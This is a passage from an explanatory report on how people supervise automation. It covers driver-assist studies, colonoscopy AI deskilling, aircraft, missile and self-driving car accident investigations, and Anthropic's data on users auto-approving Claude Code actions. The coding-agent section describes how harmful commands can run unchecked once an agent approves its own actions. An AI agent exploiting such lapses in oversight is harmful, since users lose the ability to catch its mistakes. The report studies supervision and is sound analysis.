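Other comparisons have reached similar results. Cicchino cites a study by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. She also cites Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported. However, LeBlanc and colleagues found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar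 conditions. Smoother braking might reduce crashes, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Insurance data can show large safety benefits when they exist. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that property damage claims for Mazdas fell by 13 per cent with basic emergency braking and by 39 per cent with the fullest set of features. That set included braking in reverse, which prevents common car park collisions, so its benefit is easier to detect than any benefit from partial automation. IIHS is right to treat partial automation as a convenience until there is better evidence. The studies do not show that it makes driving more dangerous, and they cover cars from 2013 to 2019, whose systems are now old.

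### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy offers a rare chance to see how well people perform on their own after working with AI. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

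Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

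Differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain the decline. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, but the researchers adjusted for both factors. The odds ratio for examinations after AI was introduced was about 0.73 in the raw figures and 0.69 after adjustment.

Something the researchers did not record might explain the drop. Sánchez lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and trends over time. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40 per cent of patients who have had growths before and in 20 per cent of everyone else. For a change in the mix of patients to produce the whole drop, the share who have had growths before would have to fall from 42 per cent to 12 per cent. The clinics would probably have noticed a change that large, but a smaller one could still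 account for part of the drop.

Comparison with clinics that never introduced AI would have made the result much easier to interpret. If the rate at those clinics had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over the same months, only about 2 points of the 6-point decline could be attributed to AI. Without such a comparison, the study is a reason for concern and for better research, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

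If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when there were none. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Researchers could distinguish a changed habit from a lost skill by stopping the use of AI and measuring how quickly the rate recovers, since a habit should change back faster.

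Later evidence conflicts with this finding. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that detection had held up in their own observational study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), with no evidence of deskilling. They accepted that the result should be interpreted cautiously and that only large, long studies could show whether AI-supported colonoscopy affects patients' health. Both results may be accurate for the clinics studied, because doctors can use the same kind of software in different ways.

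A clinic's overall detection rate also depends on the examinations done with AI. Suppose a clinic uses AI in 80 per cent of examinations and its detection rate falls by 6 percentage points in the other 20 per cent. To find more adenomas overall, it would need AI to raise the rate by more than 1.5 points in the examinations that use it. Randomised trials suggested that such gains were likely, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of routine practice have questioned them. The risk to patients would be greatest when the software is unavailable, or when a doctor who is used to it examines them at a clinic that does not have it.

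### Supervising coding agents

A *coding agent* is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asks for approval before such actions, but users can let it act without asking. This saves time, but a harmful command can then run before anyone has seen it.

Anthropic analysed its own usage logs in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, where a turn is the work the agent does after a message from the user.

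Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check every step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and checking every step may not be very effective anyway. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accept 93 per cent of approval requests, and someone who approves that often may stop reading them.

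The same figures could also reflect waning attention. An interruption rate means little unless we know how many interruptions were needed. Interrupting nine turns in 100 would be excellent if ten turns contained a serious mistake, but poor if thirty did. The high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because a careful user would accept 93 per cent of requests if 93 per cent of them were sound.

Some of the change may come from who keeps using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent approve its own actions and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product, the share using automatic approval doubles to 40 per cent (20 of the remaining 50) without anyone changing their behaviour. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks.

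Logs from Anthropic's own staff partly support the more favourable reading. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports that the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025. In the later study, the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models were improving during these months, so people may have needed to intervene less. A session can also be logged as successful even if it left a security hole that nobody finds until months later.

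Drivers and programmers both gave the machine more freedom as they got used to it. Unlike a driver, a programmer can often undo a mistake, so automatic approval is easier to defend for work on a test copy than for commands that delete customers' records. To learn whether users are supervising efficiently or not paying attention, a company could randomly assign some of them to automatic approval and test both groups with planted errors, as a hospital could test its doctors.

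## Investigations of aircraft accidents and mistaken missile fire

Studies of everyday use capture few disasters because disasters are rare. Accident investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, often with better records of its last few minutes than researchers have of ordinary use.

### How an investigation works

Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. When a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in the Java Sea in 2018, Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, led the investigation. Other countries can appoint an accredited representative, and the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* reports that Australia did so. The NTSB took part because a US company had designed and built the 737 MAX. When Air France flight 447 crashed in international waters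 in 2009, the French agency BEA led the investigation because the aircraft was registered in France.

These agencies investigate to prevent accidents, not to decide who is liable, and they depend on others to act on their recommendations. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that it does not set operating standards or certify aircraft.

Much of the evidence comes from two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reports that searchers took 23 months to recover flight 447's recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. The recorders held about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of sound. But the data recorder had stored only the airspeed shown on the left-hand display, not the airspeed on the right-hand display in front of the pilot who was flying.

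Investigators fill such gaps by reconstruction. The BEA entered the pilot's recorded control movements into a computer model of the aircraft and compared the result with the real flight. It also ran the model without those movements, and the simulated aircraft rolled slowly to one side but changed little in pitch and altitude. This but-for test is strong evidence that the pilot's movements caused the climb that began the accident. The model was valid only for conditions that test pilots had flown, so it covered less than a minute of the flight.

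Manufacturers and airlines supply much of the expertise that investigators need, although these companies have an interest in the outcome. Airbus, for instance, made special flights to measure how the aircraft vibrates near a stall. Participants in the investigation also comment on a draft before the agency publishes its findings and its statement of causes.

### What a single case can prove

One well-documented accident can disprove an assumption, such as a manufacturer's assumption that trained pilots will always recognise a certain fault. But it cannot show how often crews miss the fault, or whether the machine prevents more accidents than it causes.

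Hindsight also makes it hard to judge a crew fairly. An investigator knows which of a dozen alerts mattered and how many seconds were left, so the right action looks obvious. Investigators can guard against this by finding other crews who faced the same fault and landed safely. If those crews made the same "mistake", it cannot fully explain the crash.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.

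The copilot used the controls almost at once, so the handover was excellent by the usual measure of takeover time. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. When his colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, he lowered the nose, but not enough.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began sounding continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. One copilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

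The crew's instruments made the problem harder to understand. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. For about ten seconds, the bars showed a command to climb at 6,000 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow it, but no recorder captured what he was looking at.

The stall warning was misleading too. By design, it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

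The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus crews lost reliable speed readings in cruise. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the official procedure, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits. The crew of flight 447 did not apply it either, but that alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. Flight 447 differed mainly in its steep climb and the crew's failure to recover from it. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had practiced stalls in the simulator only at low altitude, when they expected the warning.

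Air France knew about the problem with the probes, as its crews had reported seven such incidents between May and October 2008. The airline interviewed most of the pilots involved, whose accounts were reassuring, and that autumn it decided there was no immediate threat to safety. But seven safe outcomes are weak evidence, because by the method used earlier for tests without failures, they are compatible with up to a 35 per cent chance that such an incident ends in a crash.

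The probes exceeded the certification requirements, but those requirements did not represent real conditions at high altitude. Most of the reported failures in cruise had occurred outside the range the requirements covered. Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the probes and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

Bad data, inadequate validation and a failed handover all contributed to the accident. One of the two validation failures was the regulators' assumption that pilots who lost their speed readings would keep control and quickly diagnose the problem. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption.

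### Asiana 214

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Its crew did not know that the automation had stopped controlling their speed, whereas the pilots of flight 447 knew that their autopilot had disconnected.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains how the aircraft lost automatic speed control during its approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. The automation started a climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, but it does not control speed in this mode. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

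At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, which may have falsely reassured the crew. But the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The tail struck a seawall at 106 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. Three of the 291 passengers died.

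This was a mode error of the kind Sarter and Woods described, in which a machine changes mode as a side effect of another action. The NTSB included only the crew's actions and omissions in its probable cause, among them the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, only as contributing factors. Yet the NTSB (2014) addressed 15 of its 27 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and only four to Asiana.

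The NTSB reported no faulty sensor in its summary, and the autothrottle seems to have worked as its designers intended. A handover of control can therefore fail even when the data are sound. Better validation might still have helped if Boeing had measured how many tired crews missed the change to HOLD during hurried approaches. Fatigue, poor communication and weak training in visual approaches also contributed, so a clearer display might not have been enough to prevent the accident.

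### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are the clearest case of all three causes acting together. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor on one side of the nose measured too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface, or stabiliser, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high, so a sensor stuck on a high reading would make it push the nose down repeatedly. To stop it for good, pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

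This happened on three flights, which NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Used the cutout switches after several nose-down movements | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Reversed more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
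| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | Used the cutout switches with the nose still trimmed down, then apparently reconnected the motor | 157 people died |

The first two flights were on the same aircraft. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) traces the fault to a replacement sensor that mechanics fitted in Denpasar on 28 October. The sensor read 21° too high, and the test after installation did not detect the error.

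On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain found that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were right. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches.

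He then flew on to Jakarta. None of the three checklists he used included an instruction to land, but his decision to continue was unusual. Of 30 flights in Boeing's records on which the stick shaker activated between 2001 and 2018, 21 returned, three diverted and only five continued, including this one. These records are a fairer basis for judging his decision than hindsight about what happened the next day.

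More important for the next crew, the captain did not report the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The aircraft also lacked an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors. According to KNKT, only the maintenance tasks for that alert could have fixed the problem.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same fault. The crew had to deal with the stick shaker, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and a stream of instructions from air traffic control. While the captain repeatedly corrected the nose-down movements, the first officer spent more than a minute searching for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which dealt with one symptom of the bad sensor but not with the stabiliser. At one point the crew extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, until they retracted them. They could not have known that the flaps had this effect, because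 neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered a change to the manual that described the symptoms of a bad angle reading and stressed the cutout switches. The crew used the switches, but too late. The nose was still trimmed down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. According to Ethiopia's preliminary findings, which KNKT summarises, trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered electric trim movements, so the motor had apparently been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

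### What Boeing's tests left out

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the activation. The test pilots therefore felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but did not experience the stick shaker or the speed and altitude alerts, which caused most of the confusion in the real emergency.

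Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This class determined how strict the safety requirements were.

The estimated crash risk depends heavily on how often crews are assumed to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad sensor triggers MCAS once in a million flights. If one crew in 1,000 fails to recover, there will be one crash in a billion flights. If two crews in three fail, as on the three known flights, there will be one in 1.5 million. Three flights are far too few to estimate the true failure rate, but they are enough to show that Boeing could not safely assume a rate of one in 1,000.

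Boeing's assumption had some basis, since a procedure for a runaway stabiliser existed and one crew used it successfully. But Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement, whereas MCAS acted in bursts and stopped when the pilot intervened. The captain of flight 610 may have thought each correction was working.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine the effect of all the alerts a fault can produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had warned in 2002 that existing methods for judging human error were not very satisfactory. The NTSB said its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. The Indonesian investigators did, and found mistakes by the airline's pilots and mechanics as well as flaws in design and certification, according to the Los Angeles Times article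 *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

For flight 610, each of the three causes passes the but-for test, though with different degrees of certainty:

- **Bad data:** with a correct reading, MCAS would not have activated. This is close to certain.
- **Failed handover:** the same aircraft with the same fault had landed safely the night before, after its crew used the cutout switches. Flight 610 would probably have survived if its crew had done the same early enough. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier crew had a third pilot to help.
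- **Inadequate validation:** a simulator test with the bad sensor and all its alerts would probably have shown pilots struggling. It would have prevented the crash only if Boeing had then changed the design or the training, so this is the least certain of the three.

The causes were also linked, because Boeing let a single sensor control MCAS partly on the expectation that pilots would correct any error, and its tests did not show how hard that would be. The case for blaming the handover to the pilots is weaker for the Ethiopian flight, since the crew did find the cutout switches and it is less clear what they could still have done.

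### Patriot and AEGIS

Pilots on the 737 MAX had too many alerts to interpret, while the crews of US Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war received clear classifications that were sometimes wrong. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and can fire by itself unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two incidents in which Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft and fired on them, killing three people.

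Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. A rule written for missiles gives the crew little reason to pause when the target may be a friendly aircraft. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it. In some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode, and a person who was formally in control confirmed the decision to fire on a misidentified target without independently checking the identification.

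The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. Faulty classification, a poor fit between system and task, and weak supervision again occurred together. Kahn and colleagues give much less technical detail than the crash investigations, so it is harder to say whether each failure was necessary.

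The US Navy's AEGIS system can do much the same as Patriot, but the Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a target, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. It also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so a preference for human judgement did not always lead to caution.

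It also did not prevent the Navy's worst mistake with AEGIS. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, misread the data under stress and reported a descending military aircraft.

The contrast shows that two organisations can use similar machines in very different ways, each with its own kind of error. It does not show which way is safer, because that would require counts of correct and incorrect decisions under each set of rules in comparable conditions, and a handful of disasters cannot provide them. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is poor evidence of how sailors were trained before the incident.

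### The long fall in airline accidents

Defenders of automation point out that airline accidents became much rarer during the decades when cockpits became more automated. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying "Automation has made aviation safer", even as he criticised the Asiana crew for relying on systems they did not fully understand. Kahn and colleagues agree that automation has made aviation safer.

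Automation could have made flying safer overall and still have caused the accidents that investigators found. Suppose that, without automation, airlines would have 100 crashes over some period. Automation prevents 90 of them but causes ten new ones, so 20 remain. Crashes have fallen by 80%, yet automation caused half of those that still happen. Investigators who study only crashes will not see the 90 that automation prevented.

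Automation very probably contributed to the fall in the accident rate, but the overall rate cannot show how much, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training also improved over the same period, and airlines acted on the lessons of earlier accidents.

The trend is also weak evidence about the safety of any particular feature. MCAS entered service in one of the safest periods in airline history, and two aircraft fitted with it crashed within five months of each other. Airlines also had advantages that most users of automation lack, such as professional crews, regular simulator training and mandatory recorders, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary driver has to take over.

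## Investigations of crashes in cars that a driver must supervise

The NTSB also investigates road crashes, and it has obtained second-by-second data from several in which a person was supposed to be supervising a car that drove itself. In three of them, neither the person nor the car made an emergency stop before the car hit somebody.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had modified hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing software to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped. Because the software was unfinished, an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her job was much like that of a driver using partial automation.

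The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the SUV's computers recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
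| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; a one-second delay begins |
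| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; alert sounds and software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, when the SUV was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

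Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included practice with motorised dummies. But the company had not prepared its software for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, always with an operator ready to take over.

### The delay before braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a very abrupt change in braking or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the brakes' maximum. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert.

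If the danger remained after the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even when harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber said it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which outnumber real ones when hazards are rare.

By a rough calculation, if the design had let the SUV brake in the last 1.2 seconds, it would have hit the woman at about 14 mph instead of 39. The SUV travelled about 22 metres in that time, and police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The calculation assumes that the brakes would have taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked at that rate. Braking would also have given the woman slightly longer to move out of the way.

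The Volvo SUV came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

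Those results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its system was specified to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed when the simulated braking began. But even an imperfect factory system could still have been better than no emergency braking.

After the crash, Uber and Volvo found a way to run both systems together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

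### How Uber supervised its operators

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the software's status, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

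If the operator had been watching the road, she would probably have seen the woman. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The operator had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and familiarity may have made watching the road seem less urgent.

Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars but left no colleague in the car who might have noticed the phone.

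Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It usually checked video after a report of misconduct, so more operators probably broke the rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. The company also had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

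The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But the operator's inattention, the software's errors and the lack of provision for jaywalkers each pass the but-for test, meaning that the crash would not have happened without it. These causes were not independent, because Uber had relied on the operator to make up for the software's known limits.

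### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, killing three people in total.

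The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane. Investigators could not determine why, though its driver had a very high blood alcohol level. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

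The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring camera recorded these glances in the last five seconds:

- **Central screen:** 1.4 seconds, followed by 0.4 seconds on the road.
- **Central screen:** 1.6 seconds, followed by 0.4 seconds on the road.
- **Central screen:** 1 second, followed by 0.2 seconds on the road.

The car warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. The system therefore rated this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In principle, someone could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without a warning.

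The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March at 3.16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

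The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen every time.

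This shows that she could have used a phone without getting a warning, but not that she did. Investigators never obtained her phone, and its records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, so the NTSB calls phone use likely rather than certain. Her intoxication could also explain why she failed to react while looking ahead.

### Why the Fords did not brake

According to the Philadelphia car's recorder, the sensors were tracking another car two seconds before impact, which had just swerved around the Elantra. They detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. The system rated its confidence as 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

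The camera had not identified a threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can mistake a bridge or road sign for a stopped vehicle. Ford therefore required strong evidence from both sensors before the car would brake hard.

Ford had also designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, again to avoid false alarms. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit. In the San Antonio crash, the module that would have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

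The Mach-E had done well in tests of collision warning and emergency braking with a stopped car ahead. The table compares the highest speeds in those tests with the speeds of the crashes.

| Test or crash | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| US government test of emergency braking | 25 |
| IIHS test of emergency braking | 25 |
| US government test of collision warning | 45 |
| Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme | 50 |
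| Philadelphia crash | 72.4 |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 |

Braking distance rises with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 1 g needs about 21 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 186 feet from 74.7 mph, plus the distance it covers while the brakes take hold. At the San Antonio speed and at night, the sensors would therefore have had to identify the stopped car from about nine times as far away as in the slower tests.

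According to the manual, the Ford's braking system could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though darkness could reduce its performance. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond reliably to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. That may be a fair account of the technology, but drivers could not have learned about this limitation from good test scores.

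Speed was a separate problem in Philadelphia. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, and the Ford's braking would have been much closer to its tested range. The Ford had a feature that could adjust its speed to posted limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, she could have set it to go 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in that work zone.

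In both cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due partly to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as one in Philadelphia. The NTSB did not mention the monitoring system in either statement of cause, although it criticised the system at length elsewhere and asked Ford to change it.

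### What a better monitor would have caught

Euro NCAP's requirements for a top safety rating are stricter than Ford's design was.

| Feature | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away continuously | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
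| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Detected in specified positions |

The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30 seconds before the crash, which would have exceeded the European limit. None of his last three glances back at the road would have reset the count. A system that met the European requirements should therefore have detected his distraction.

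It is less certain that another warning would have saved anyone. The Ford had already warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was almost 900 feet ahead and in view, but he soon looked back at the screen. More frequent warnings might have kept his eyes on the road for longer, or he might have learned to stop them with slightly longer glances, much as Tesla drivers in the month-long study learned to time their responses.

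The NTSB therefore also wants cars that keep drivers involved. One method is to let the driver and the car steer together, with the car holding the middle of the lane less precisely. The driver feels this imprecision and is less likely to rely on the system completely. This cannot work when the driver's hands are off the wheel, so hands-free systems depend more heavily on the camera.

### Tesla's recall and the lawsuits

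The NTSB had seen similar problems in Teslas using Autopilot. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip but had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for only 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or there was too little information. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

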